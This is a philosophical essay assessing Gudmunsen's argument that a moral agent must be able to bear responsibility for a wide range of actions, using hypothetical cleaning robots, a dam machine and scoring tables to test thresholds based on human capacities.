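# Moral agency and the range of responsibility: whether robots with narrow responsibilities can be moral agents

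## What moral agency and responsibility mean

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong. On the usual view, it can also be appropriate to praise or blame a moral agent for those actions. Ordinary adult humans are moral agents. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether a robot or computer program could be one too (an "artificial moral agent"). Part of the argument is about how many kinds of things a being must be able to be responsible for to count as a moral agent.

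A cleaning robot and a human cleaner work in the same building on different nights. Each leaves a corridor dangerously wet, and each time someone slips and breaks a wrist. We would naturally say that both were responsible for the floor. But the human cleaner could also have been responsible for failing to put out the warning sign, walking past the injured person, or lying to the manager that a pipe had burst. At home, the same cleaner can break a promise or neglect a child. The robot can wash floors badly, and perhaps run into someone, but it makes no promises and has nobody to lie to. Whether it is responsible even for the wet corridor depends on what "responsible" means and on what kind of thing the robot is.

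### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Gudmunsen (2023), in the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, builds on a definition of agency by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On their definition, an agent has states that represent its surroundings and states that specify how it requires things to be, and it can process the two together and intervene when they don't match. This differs from the everyday sense in which estate agents and pieces of software are "agents", which is roughly that they do a job on someone's behalf. A robot vacuum cleaner meets the philosophical definition because it holds a map of the room, has the goal of a clean floor, and adjusts its route to fit the map. Bees and slugs also meet it, but a thermometer does not, and neither does a hurricane, however much damage it does. Gudmunsen deliberately sets a low bar at this stage, requiring only that it be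 appropriate in some sense, perhaps a metaphorical one, to describe the machine as having beliefs and goals.

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, quotes two definitions from reference works. One defines moral agents as agents "expected to meet the demands of morality", and the other defines them as agents to whom responsibility can be attributed. The first concerns the standards that apply to a being, and the second concerns what others may hold against it. Most writers assume that a being that fits one definition also fits the other, though some separate the two.

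*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) distinguishes moral agents, who can do wrong, from moral patients, whom others can wrong. The person with the broken wrist is both. A cat asleep in the corridor is probably only a patient, like the simple animals Müller (2020) describes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. Müller adds that philosophers normally take every agent to be a patient as well. On that view, an artificial moral agent would have rights as well as responsibilities. Behdadi and Munthe do not assume any such link.

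Some authors use "artificial moral agent" for much simpler machines. Müller lists four types that James Moor distinguished in 2006. Ethical impact agents are machines whose use has ethical consequences, such as robot jockeys. Implicit ethical agents have safe conduct built into them, as a good autopilot does. Explicit ethical agents work out what to do, for instance by estimating the utility of different options. Full ethical agents make ethical judgments and can reasonably justify them, and Moor's example is an average adult human. A cleaning robot that stops when it touches a foot is roughly an implicit ethical agent. Only the full ethical agent is clearly a moral agent in the usual sense, so a claim that artificial moral agents already exist may be true only in a weaker sense.

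### Hart's four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" is even more ambiguous. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, and responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, and courts held him legally responsible for the deaths. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia article *Responsibility* sets out the four senses that Hart found in the story, and all four also apply to the wet corridor example.

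Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, such as the cleaner's duty to leave the corridor safe to walk on. If a manager assigns the corridor to the robot, people may say that the robot is "responsible for the third floor", though they may mean only that it is the machine that cleans there. Causal responsibility means having brought about the outcome. The cleaner's mop made the floor wet on one night and the robot's leaking tank did on the other, and a burst pipe could be responsible in the same way. A person can be causally responsible without being to blame, as in Johnson's example of a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack and causes a crash.

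Someone has liability responsibility when they have to pay, make amends or sometimes just give an account of what happened. The person with the broken wrist may have a claim against the cleaning company or the robot's manufacturer. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe, so somebody may be liable for the robot's puddle even if nobody did anything wrong. Capacity responsibility is the psychological ability to reason and to understand and control one's own behaviour. A cleaner who mopped the corridor while sleepwalking would temporarily lack it.

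Johnson then combines these parts to explain blameworthiness. People are typically blameworthy when they had the capacity, did something they were not supposed to do (failing in a role, for instance), and thereby caused some harm. A bank's night guard who forgets to check a door and so lets in a burglar meets all three conditions, as does the cleaner who forgets the sign. The robot can clearly cause harm, and one can at least argue that it has a role. Nearly all of the philosophical disagreement is about the capacity.

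A robot's "narrow responsibilities" can refer to a narrow role or to a narrow capacity for responsibility. A lighthouse keeper whose only duty is to keep the lamp lit has a narrow role, but could be responsible for as many kinds of thing as anybody else. The robot also has a narrow role, but it may not be capable of responsibility for anything outside it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a related distinction between prospective responsibility, such as the duties attached to a role, and retrospective responsibility, which involves judging someone for what they have done. Philosophers who write about moral responsibility mostly mean the retrospective kind, together with the capacities that make a being eligible for it.

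### Control and knowledge

Having the general capacity for responsibility does not make someone responsible for everything they bring about. According to Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, the idea that responsibility rests on two abilities goes back at least to Aristotle. These are the ability to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the ability to direct one's own behaviour. For a particular action, they become the knowledge condition and the control condition.

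The control condition requires that an agent have enough control over an action to be responsible for it. If a colleague shoves the cleaner into the bucket, the cleaner did not control the spill. The knowledge condition requires that the agent be aware of the relevant facts, or could reasonably be expected to be. If someone has filled the detergent bottle with floor polish, a cleaner who had no way of telling has an excuse, but one who smelled the polish and carried on does not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect may not be blameworthy for it.

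Knowledge also helps determine whether an agent who is responsible for an action is responsible for its results. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio's principle is roughly that if an agent is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the agent meets the relevant conditions on knowledge, then the agent is also responsible for Y. The cleaner is responsible for leaving the floor wet, the wet floor caused the fall, and cleaners know that people slip on wet floors, so the cleaner is responsible for the injured wrist.

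It is harder to say what counts as enough control. One traditional answer is that the agent must have been able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with a thought experiment. Black wants Jones to perform some action and will interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones performs the action unprompted, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics doubt that the example removes every alternative. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that the relevant control depends on how the action actually came about. The process that produced it must be the agent's own, and it must be responsive to reasons, so that it would have produced a different action in at least some cases where there was good reason to act differently. The pattern of responses must make sense as a whole and include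 responses to some moral considerations. A robot that turns back at the top of the stairs responds to something like a reason, but not obviously to a moral one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) distinguishes two uses of "autonomous" that are easily confused. In philosophy, an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically their own. In computer science, an autonomous system can carry out complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop. A robot that cleans an office block unattended until morning is autonomous in the computer science sense, but this doesn't imply that it is autonomous in the philosophical sense.

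### Reactive attitudes

How someone injured on a wet floor reacts depends largely on why the floor was wet. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) begins from reactions of this kind. If someone treads on another person's hand, it may hurt just as much whether it was an accident or an act of contempt, but contempt provokes a resentment that the accident does not. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", meaning responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show one another. These attitudes rest on a demand that others show some degree of goodwill. Many philosophers now understand being responsible as being someone toward whom such attitudes are fitting.

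Strawson noticed that people fend off resentment in two ways, which Gary Watson labelled excuses and exemptions. "He didn't know" and "He couldn't help it" are excuses. They concern one injury and leave the person as answerable as before for everything else. "He's only a child" is an exemption. It takes the person, at least for now, out of the group from whom one can demand goodwill. Toward someone exempt, people tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see a case "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". A manager who finds the robot's puddle and rings the service engineer takes something very like this attitude. Excuses line up fairly well with the knowledge and control conditions, and exemptions with a lack of capacity.

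Philosophers disagree about whether a community's practice of holding people responsible is what makes them responsible. On one reading of Strawson, it is, and there is no prior fact for the practice to get right. Fischer and Ravizza objected that this threatens to put every community's practices beyond criticism. R. Jay Wallace takes a middle position, that there are facts about responsibility but they depend partly on our practices and on the norms of fairness that govern them. If the tenants of the building came to resent the cleaning robot, the reading of Strawson above would seem to make the robot responsible, but resentment alone does not seem to be enough.

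### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Suppose the cleaner leaves the sign in the cupboard every night because of a settled view that people should look where they are going. One can hold this against the cleaner in at least three ways. The omission expresses something about the cleaner's character (attributability). The manager can ask the cleaner to justify it and can find fault with the answer (answerability). It can also be fitting for the injured person to blame the cleaner or for the employer to impose a sanction (accountability). Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, and David Shoemaker added answerability as a third kind, though other authors use that term differently.

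Many philosophers think a person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. Susan Wolf imagined a man called JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raised him to be a similar tyrant. JoJo tortures people, wants to, and is happy to be someone who wants to, so his cruelty fully expresses his values. Wolf argued that it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. In Watson's terms, his acts are attributable to him, but his accountability is doubtful. Others, including T. M. Scanlon, reply that people can be blamed for any act that expresses their judgments. Anyone who calls a robot responsible therefore needs to say which kind of responsibility they mean, since accountability is the most demanding kind on many views and the one people usually have in mind when they talk about blame.

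### Two views and two questions about machines

Behdadi and Munthe divide the debate on artificial moral agents into two camps. On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be phenomenally conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be that agent. Deborah Johnson holds a version of this view and requires that an action arise from the agent's own beliefs, desires and similar mental states. On the functionalist view, moral agency consists only of suitable behaviour, which the standard view regards as merely an outward sign of the important capacities. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, the best-known defenders of functionalism in this debate, require only that a system interact with its surroundings, change its state without an immediate outside prompt, and revise its own rules in response to what happens. Behdadi and Munthe suspect that the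 two views conflict less than their supporters suppose.

Both views mostly concern whether a machine can bear any responsibility at all, even for a single wet corridor. Whether it can bear responsibility for a wide enough range of things is a separate question, which matters only if moral agency requires such a range, as Gudmunsen holds (the breadth condition). A machine that can bear no responsibility fails this condition, but one that can bear some may still fail it. Someone could grant that the robot is fully to blame for the corridor and still deny that it is a moral agent, because corridors are all it could ever be to blame for. Someone else could reply that being responsible for one corridor is enough to make it a moral agent.

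## The argument that a moral agent must be able to bear a wide range of responsibilities

Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must be able to bear responsibility for a wide range of actions. His argument for this breadth condition takes up only a few pages of his thesis, and he presents it mostly as a charitable reading of what other philosophers already believe. Many of them say that a moral agent must be responsible. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a moral agent may not be responsible for anything at the moment. Gudmunsen suggests they mean that a moral agent must have "the capacity to be responsible for a sufficiently wide range of actions".

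He does not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moral agency is a resilient status. An agent keeps it unless the agent's capacities change significantly.
2. Anything that a resilient status requires must also be resilient.
3. Moral agency requires responsibility of some kind.
4. Responsibility is either episodic (being responsible for a particular action or outcome) or dispositional (having a standing capacity to be responsible for things).
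5. Episodic responsibility comes and goes, so it is not resilient.
6. Therefore, moral agency requires dispositional responsibility.
7. Dispositional responsibility is the capacity to be responsible for a sufficient range of actions.
8. Therefore, a moral agent must have the capacity to be responsible for a sufficient range of actions.

Some philosophers reject premise 3, but it helps to grant it for now and look at the rest.

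### Resilience

Gudmunsen supports the first premise with two cases. In one, a wily agent can respond to moral reasons but always refuses to. In the other, physical constraint or coercion stops an agent from responding to them. Neither seems to stop being a moral agent. If refusal were enough to end moral agency, people could opt out of it by ignoring morality. Losing the status takes a bigger change, such as dementia, brain damage or a coma, and the loss may be temporary. On Gudmunsen's view, children lack the status and gain it at some point as they grow up.

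Changes of this size are usually slow or rare in human beings, but they might not be in a machine. An engineer could install software that gave a robot all the relevant capacities, and remove it the next day. Gudmunsen's premise allows for this, since the robot's capacities would have changed both times. So a status that is resilient in his sense doesn't depend on what the agent happens to be doing, but it could still be short-lived.

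The second premise is nearly right. If being a moral agent at a given moment requires having some feature at that moment, then someone who is a moral agent for forty years must have the feature for forty years. But a lasting status can also depend on a brief event. People remain graduates for life because they once passed some exams. Similarly, a being might be a moral agent because it has been responsible for something at least once, in which case episodic responsibility would be enough.

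To rule this out, Gudmunsen needs a moral agent who has never been responsible for anything. His own examples are a prisoner and Prometheus bound to a rock. They may be unable to act, so they fail the control condition, but they are still moral agents. The examples are slightly unlucky, because Prometheus is on the rock for stealing fire from the gods, and he is as responsible for the theft in chains as he was before. Most prisoners have done something too. A better example might be someone who is completely paralysed from early childhood and grows up listening, thinking and coming to understand right and wrong. This person has never had the chance to do anything, but seems to be a moral agent by adulthood. (Some philosophers would say that such a person could still be responsible for attitudes, such as nursing a grudge. On their view, it is hard to find a moral agent with no episodic responsibility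 at all.)

### Episodic and dispositional responsibility

Gudmunsen explains that "he is a responsible person" normally describes a disposition, while "he is responsible for protecting the welfare of others" describes an episode.

Neither remark is an ideal example, because people who call someone "a responsible person" usually mean that the person is conscientious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this virtue as a separate sense of the word. Nicole Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility: Distinguishing Virtue from Capacity*, argues that the virtue and the capacity can each occur without the other. People praise consistently well-behaved young children for being responsible, even though the children can't yet respond properly to normative demands. Some badly behaved adults have that capacity but are thoroughly irresponsible. The virtue also comes in degrees, whereas people tend to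 treat the capacity as something one either has or lacks. A cleaning robot that hasn't missed a corridor in ten years might earn the same sort of praise as the children, but this wouldn't show that it could ever be to blame for anything.

Responsibility for protecting the welfare of others is an unclear case of episodic responsibility, because it sounds like what Hart called role responsibility, which a parent or a lifeguard can have for decades. Being responsible for leaving the gate open last night would be a clearer case.

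The distinction itself is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws it without these complications, between having the relevant capacities and having exercised them in a particular piece of behaviour.

It is less clear that episodic responsibility "comes and goes". Ten years later, the cleaner who left the corridor wet is still responsible for the broken wrist. But Gudmunsen has another reason, which seems better, for thinking that moral agency can't depend on particular episodes. Two people can be responsible for entirely different things and both be moral agents.

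Together with the example of the paralysed person, it gives good reason to accept the modest conclusion that a moral agent must be capable of being responsible for something. Philosophers often define a responsible agent this way. Whether a moral agent must be capable of being responsible for many kinds of thing depends entirely on premise 7.

### From a lasting capacity to a wide one

Gudmunsen arrives at the idea of breadth by trying to define dispositional responsibility in terms of episodic responsibility. Someone might be dispositionally responsible if they are episodically responsible for a large enough proportion of actions, or they might have to be responsible for a certain amount of consequences, through either a few very influential actions or many minor ones. He thinks both definitions are along the right lines but finds neither compelling, and he doesn't explain what is wrong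 with them.

Measuring the range of responsibility by the proportion of actions an agent is responsible for, or by their consequences, raises problems. If the cleaning robot is responsible for every floor it cleans and does nothing else, it is responsible for 100% of its actions. That is a higher proportion than most people's, because people sometimes act by reflex or in honest ignorance, yet the robot's responsibilities have no variety. If consequences are the measure, a machine that only opened and closed the gate of a dam could be responsible for the fate of a whole valley, while a hermit might be responsible for almost nothing that affects anybody. Neither definition works for the person who has never been able to act, because there are no consequences to add up and the proportion of actions is zero out of zero.

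Gudmunsen interprets both definitions as being about breadth. He writes that a robot might reasonably be episodically responsible for cleaning the floor, but not for very many other things. Humans are adaptive and can be responsible for a wide range of things, so he thinks they are rightly called dispositionally responsible. The robot is the only case in the argument that bears directly on breadth, and he gives it one sentence. Readers who already feel that the robot falls short will agree with him, but he offers little to persuade anyone else.

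The earlier premises don't show that a moral agent's capacity for responsibility must be wide, because a capacity can last a long time without being wide. A robot might be able to bear responsibility only for floors, yet keep this capacity for fifty years, whether it was mopping, charging or in storage. Its responsibility would be dispositional and as resilient as any human being's, but extremely narrow. Many dispositions are like this. Salt in a jar, for example, stays soluble in water without having to be soluble in a range of other liquids.

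Gudmunsen's introduction of resilience in the thesis doesn't close the gap. He says there that an agent can't be a moral agent for some actions and then, a minute later and without significant changes, fail to be one for others. This combines the claim that moral agency is stable over time with the claim that it doesn't vary between kinds of action. The second claim would count against the floor robot's being a moral agent, because the robot would be one when it mopped the corridor and not when it blocked the fire exit. But the cases of refusal and coercion support only the first claim. Someone who thinks that the robot is a moral agent in a limited domain would reject the second, and Gudmunsen gives no separate argument for it.

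The philosophers he reinterprets don't give one either, at least in the passages he quotes. Carissa Véliz equates being a moral agent with being responsible for one's moral actions. Mark Rowlands says that moral agents are responsible for their motives and actions, and so can be morally evaluated for them. Stephanie Collins, who writes about groups, says that moral agency implies several capacities, including those for reasoning about morality, acquiring duties and being blameworthy. None of them mentions a range. Charity supports reading them as meaning a capacity for responsibility, since otherwise a paralysed person would be a counterexample, but there is no similar reason to read a wide range into what they say.

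The rest of the thesis also relies little on the breadth condition. In the introduction, Gudmunsen says that moral agents are "generally responsible" for their actions, but in the conclusion he says only that they are "responsible". He argues that existing machines are not moral agents because people designed them and because they defer to human moral judgments, not because they are too narrow. He even uses something like the proportion test here, saying that an agent can still be responsible in general if it lacks autonomy for a small proportion of its actions, but not if it lacks autonomy for a large proportion. A robot that had full autonomy over its floors and did nothing else would pass this test but fail the breadth condition. Gudmunsen's later work on responsibility has concentrated on design, and few if any philosophers have published replies to the breadth condition.

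### Reasons for requiring breadth

The gap might still be filled by arguing that the capacity for moral responsibility is wide by its nature. If the robot understands that it shouldn't leave the corridor wet because somebody could get hurt, it should also see a reason not to park across the fire exit or leave bleach where a toddler can reach it. If it sees no such reasons, we begin to doubt that it understood the one about the corridor. Gudmunsen uses a similar example elsewhere in the thesis: someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so may fail to conclude that eating chicken is wrong.

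*Artificial Persons* (2026), which draws on John Rawls's political philosophy, describes one of the moral powers of persons as "a quite general mode of normative competence", the ability to form judgments and restrain one's actions in light of a wide range of moral norms. Gudmunsen similarly requires a moral agent to respond to moral reasons as a general class, so an agent that could respond to only one or a very few of them would not qualify. He adds that such limited agents may not exist, since Fischer and Ravizza hold that anyone who can respond to one moral reason can respond to many.

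This seems right, but it supports requiring a wide range of moral reasons, while the breadth condition is about a wide range of actions. Suppose the machine at the dam understands morality thoroughly. It knows what a flood would do to the people downstream, remembers what the engineers promised the farmers, and worries about whether the two villages get a fair share of the water, but it can only move the gate. This machine looks like a far better candidate for moral agency than the floor robot, even though it can't do more kinds of things. And if a broad understanding of moral reasons is what matters, Gudmunsen's condition on moral reasons already requires it, so a second condition about the range of responsibility would add nothing.

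Alternatively, breadth might be evidence of the capacity. A pupil who can solve only the problems in last year's exam has probably memorised the answers. Similarly, a robot that avoids harming people only by keeping floors dry is probably following a rule about floors. That explanation would be less plausible if the robot also avoided harm in the kitchen, on the stairs and in what it said to visitors.

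But something can be evidence for a capacity without being required for it. A robot could in principle have a real but narrow capacity that is hard to assess. An examiner could also collect evidence without leaving the corridor, by checking whether the robot changes its behaviour when a blind resident is on the way, when a child is crawling on the floor, or when people are running out of a burning building and a wet patch matters more than usual. *Artificial Persons* notes that testers can in principle run counterfactual tests on AI systems that they can't run on humans. If the robot did well in hundreds of such variations, its inability to make promises would be a weak reason to doubt that it responds to the risk of injury.

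Finally, breadth might matter because calling someone a moral agent implies that we can treat them as responsible in many ways. If a new neighbour is a moral agent, we can accept their promises, lend them a key, ask them to explain themselves and resent it if they lie, without first checking that they have the capacity for each of these. Calling the floor robot a moral agent would encourage the same expectations, nearly all of them mistaken. Gudmunsen makes a similar point about the view that moral agents needn't be capable of responsibility at all. He points out that how we treat agents depends heavily on that capacity, so a theory on which some moral agents lacked it would be awkward to use. The same could be said, to a lesser degree, of a theory on which some moral agents are responsible only for floors.

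This is the only one of the three reasons that directly supports requiring a wide range of actions. But titles can have restrictions. Some driving licences cover mopeds but not lorries, and nobody concludes that their holders can't really drive a moped. People could likewise avoid the misunderstanding by calling the robot "a moral agent as far as floors are concerned". The robot would be the same under either description. On this justification, the breadth condition is therefore partly a proposal about how to use a word, and how wide the range must be depends on what people want the word for.

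### A formal statement

It helps to write the condition more exactly. For any being x, let R(x) be the set of action types for which x could meet both the control condition and the knowledge condition, given the capacities that x has now. The breadth condition is then:

x is a moral agent only if m(R(x)) ≥ t

Here m is some measure of the size of a set and t is the threshold. The simplest choice for m is the number of members. Gudmunsen leaves the threshold undefined and suggests using human beings as the standard if one is needed.

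The word "could" allows for people who are unable to act. Let E(x) be the set of actions for which x is currently responsible. For a prisoner in chains who has never done anything, E(x) is empty, but R(x) is as large as anyone else's because only the chains prevent the prisoner from acting. Both conditions must hold in the same situation, so R(x) is usually smaller than the set of things x can do. A hospital robot may control whether it drives from the infectious ward to the maternity ward, but if it cannot find out about infections, spreading one is not in R(x), even if many patients fall ill.

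This notation makes the gap in the argument clear. Resilience means that R(x) stays the same until x's capacities change, and a set with one member can meet that condition. The modest conclusion, that a moral agent must be capable of being responsible for something, requires only that R(x) is not empty. If m counts members, that means t = 1. Gudmunsen needs a reason for a higher t and a way of counting the members of R(x).

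### Counting actions

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a hotel with 500 rooms and, for the sake of argument, can be responsible for how it cleans each of them. R(x) has 500 members if cleaning each room counts as a separate action type, but only one if they all count as "cleaning a room". If the threshold is 100, the same robot meets it on the first description but not on the second.

Now add two other machines. A household robot can be responsible for twelve kinds of chore. Eleven of these take place in one room each, and the twelfth is cleaning the floors of eight rooms. A triage machine works in a single emergency department and can be responsible for two things: deciding the order in which patients see a doctor, and raising the alarm when someone in the waiting room gets worse. Suppose also that we give each kind of action a weight for its gravity, with 1 for a chore and 50 for a decision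 on which lives depend. (The numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them.)

| Machine | Actions counted room by room | Kinds of action | Kinds of action weighted by gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel cleaning robot | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Household robot | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Triage machine | 2 | 2 | 100 |

Only the household robot passes a threshold of 10 kinds of action, and only the triage machine passes a threshold of 50 on the weighted measure.

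Some comparisons don't have this problem. If a human cleaner can be responsible for everything that the hotel robot can be responsible for, and for other things as well, then R(robot) is a subset of R(human). The human's set is then at least as large however finely one divides the actions, provided one divides them the same way for both. So "humans can be responsible for a wider range of things than floor robots" is a sound claim. The problem arises when neither set contains the other, as with the household robot and the triage machine, or when a single being has to reach a fixed number of responsibilities.

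Weighting by gravity seems mistaken in any case. It reintroduces the amount of consequences as a criterion, which Gudmunsen found unconvincing, and it measures importance rather than range. A machine with one action of weight 1,000 would score higher than all three machines in the table.

That leaves the question of how to divide actions into kinds. AI researchers have a similar problem when they describe how general a system is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel with five levels of generality. An agent at the lowest level can master one task, such as a single game, but can't transfer its abilities even to closely related areas. At the third level, it can work in several areas that involve different cognitive abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. At the fifth, it can do the whole range of human cognitive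 tasks. Responsibility for 500 hotel rooms would not rank a robot high on this scale, because the rooms all call for the same abilities.

One can't use the scale as it is, since a system that plays chess, translates and writes verse may cover several cognitive areas without being responsible for anything in them. But one could copy its method and sort actions by the moral reasons that bear on them. Cleaning room 1 and cleaning room 2 would then be one kind of action, because the same few reasons apply to both. Feeding the cat would be a different kind from locking the front door. The machine at the dam makes only one sort of movement, but it would have a fairly wide range, because by moving its gate it could drown people, break an agreement or treat one village unfairly.

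This looks like the least arbitrary way to count, and it gives the intuitively right result for the dam and the hotel. Someone still has to decide whether the risk of slipping and the risk of poisoning are one reason or two. Counting this way also creates a problem for Gudmunsen. If the range of actions is really a range of moral reasons, his condition on responsibility nearly repeats his condition on moral reasons. The condition on moral reasons would already require the range, and the condition on responsibility would add only that the agent must be able to act on those reasons with enough control and knowledge to be responsible.

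### Capacities an agent has and capacities it could acquire

R(x) depends on the capacities that x has now. Without this restriction, a newborn baby would have a very large R(x) because it may have many responsibilities as an adult, yet babies are not moral agents. Similarly, the capacities a robot might gain from a planned software update do not count towards its present R(x). The update may make the robot capable of much more, but the same is true of any computer on which someone might install the right program.

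Gudmunsen explains a capacity, crudely by his own account, as a process that can produce an effect unless something prevents it. This separates the prisoner from the baby quite well. The prisoner can act as soon as somebody removes his chains, without any change in him. Nothing is blocking the baby, but it needs years of growth and upbringing to develop the relevant process. The robot waiting for its update is like the baby, even though it only has to wait until midnight. If the manufacturer had already installed the program and locked it until the customer paid, the robot would be more like the prisoner.

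Learning is harder to classify. A hotel cleaner who has never used a carpet shampooer can learn to use one in half an hour, and could learn any of thousands of other tasks by next month. If none of these tasks belongs in R(x), an adult human's range is much smaller than it first appears. Gudmunsen calls humans "generally adaptive" when he contrasts them with the floor robot, so he seems to want at least some of these tasks to count. But if everything an agent could learn belongs in R(x), it is difficult to exclude the baby from the moral agents.

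A possible compromise is to include what the agent could set about learning for itself, in response to reasons it can already recognise. The cleaner hears that a guest has a severe allergy, realises that the usual spray might be dangerous, and reads the label. A baby can't do anything like this, and neither can a robot that passively receives whatever its manufacturer sends. But a machine that noticed it didn't know enough to clean a room safely, and then found and installed what it needed, would have some claim to the wider range, because it had the ability to do this before the installation. The floor robot has no such ability, and this may be a more important difference between it and the human cleaner than how many things each can do today.

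## Using human beings as the standard for how wide is wide enough

Gudmunsen's fallback threshold for the breadth condition is human equivalence, which means a robot's range of responsibility is wide enough if it roughly matches a typical human adult's.

Gudmunsen had already used the same standard for moral reasons. One measure of whether an agent responds to them adequately is whether it does roughly as well as typical humans. The agent doesn't have to explain itself, so he allows for a person who cannot speak and has no concept of a moral reason, but who responds to such reasons out of sympathy or through refined mimicry.

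Gudmunsen calls human equivalence "the lowest bar that is uncontroversial". He doesn't claim it is the true threshold for either condition, and thinks finding that threshold would involve working out what kinds of mechanism could meet the conditions.

### The adult human as prototype

He uses human beings as the standard because people developed the concept of moral agency to describe humans and still mostly apply it to them. A theory on which most humans were not moral agents would be a theory of something else. He compares adult humans to the International Prototype Kilogram, the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram until 2019. He thinks discarding the human prototype before agreeing on the conditions for moral agency would be as unwise as throwing away the cylinder before agreeing on exactly what a kilogram was.

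This seems right, but it doesn't support a minimum range of responsibility. The cylinder fixed the size of a unit, and plenty of things with mass weigh less than a kilogram. A prototype also doesn't show which of its features matter. The cylinder was shiny, about four centimetres tall and kept near Paris, and a kilogram of feathers need not be any of these. Human adults can be responsible for a wide range of things, but they also have childhoods and need sleep. We need a further argument that their range of responsibility is relevant to moral agency and that having a childhood and needing sleep are not.

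Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä observed that most people firmly believe robots are not moral agents, and that philosophers have therefore felt a need to sharpen the conditions for moral agency to include adult humans and exclude machines. Gudmunsen thinks this is a poor way to build a theory because our intuitions about cases can be wrong, as when most people judge that a tomato is not a fruit. But the breadth condition is open to the same criticism. Its main support is the feeling that a floor robot isn't enough of an agent, and setting the threshold at human equivalence guarantees that result.

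### What an uncontroversial bar can show

Suppose some examiners disagree about the pass mark for an exam. The strictest wants 70 and the most lenient wants 40. All of them would pass a script with 75 marks, but they would disagree about one with 55. Anyone who wants to fail that script has to argue that the stricter examiners are right.

Human equivalence works in the same way. If a robot could be responsible for as wide a range of things as a human adult, its range would be wide enough on anybody's view, but a narrower range might also be enough. Human equivalence is therefore an uncontroversial standard for what is sufficient, whereas the breadth condition is a claim about what is necessary.

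In the notation introduced earlier, m(R(x)) is the size of x's range of responsibility and t is the threshold. Let h be the score of the narrowest human adult who is a moral agent. Since that person is a moral agent, t can't be higher than h. And since a moral agent must be capable of being responsible for something, t is at least 1 if m counts kinds of action. So:

1 ≤ t ≤ h

If the floor robot can be responsible for anything, it falls within these limits, and so do most of the other machines people argue about. The human prototype sets the upper limit but doesn't determine where between the two limits the threshold lies.

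Gudmunsen's choice makes more sense given his aim, which is to show that artificial moral agents are possible. He expects anyone who argues for this from a weak definition to be accused of begging the question. A high standard is the cautious choice for him, because a machine that could meet it could also meet any lower one. Someone who wants to show that narrow robots are not moral agents should instead be cautious by using a standard so low that even generous theorists think it necessary.

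The standard is also open to some dispute. A philosopher who thinks moral agency requires consciousness would not accept a robot as a moral agent merely because it matched human performance in every area of life, though the objection would not be that the robot's range was too narrow.

### Which human being sets the standard

"A typical human adult" might mean the average adult, the least capable adult who still counts as a moral agent, or anyone within a normal range. The choice makes a large difference, as an invented example shows.

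We can compare five beings by dividing life into ten areas and giving each being one point for every area in which it could be responsible for most of what it might do. Asha and Ben are adults. Asha has no unusual limitations. Ben runs a restaurant kitchen and is bringing up two children, but a stroke has left him unable to work with numbers or official documents, or to drive safely. Chloe is fourteen. The cleaning robot is the one from the corridor, and the assistant is a program that handles an office's letters, accounts and rotas. For the sake of argument, we assume that machines can be responsible wherever they have enough control and information.

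| Area of life | Asha | Ben | Chloe | Cleaning robot | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking after a building | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Caring for children or animals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First aid and rescue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping promises | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honesty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other people's secrets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Supervising colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
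| Money | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Taxes and official forms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **6** | **1** | **6** |

Suppose adults in this society score 9 on average, nearly all of them score between 7 and 10, and the lowest-scoring adult whom everyone accepts as a moral agent scores 6.

If the average adult sets the standard, only Asha passes. Ben and every other adult who scores below 9 fail. This can't be right, because many people in almost any population are below average. If the standard is the normal range, Ben passes too, but Chloe and the assistant narrowly fail. If the standard is the least capable adult moral agent, everyone passes except the cleaning robot.

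Gudmunsen's words "roughly" and "typical" suggest a normal range, which needs a lower limit. If we set the limit statistically, for example by leaving out the lowest 2% of adults, then whether Ben is a moral agent could depend on how capable his neighbours are. If we set it at the least capable adult who is a moral agent, we need to know who is a moral agent before we can apply the standard. We could begin with clear cases such as Asha and work down to less capable adults. That would soon include Ben, but it would stop helping at about the point where people begin to disagree about who is a moral agent, and we need the standard to settle those disagreements.

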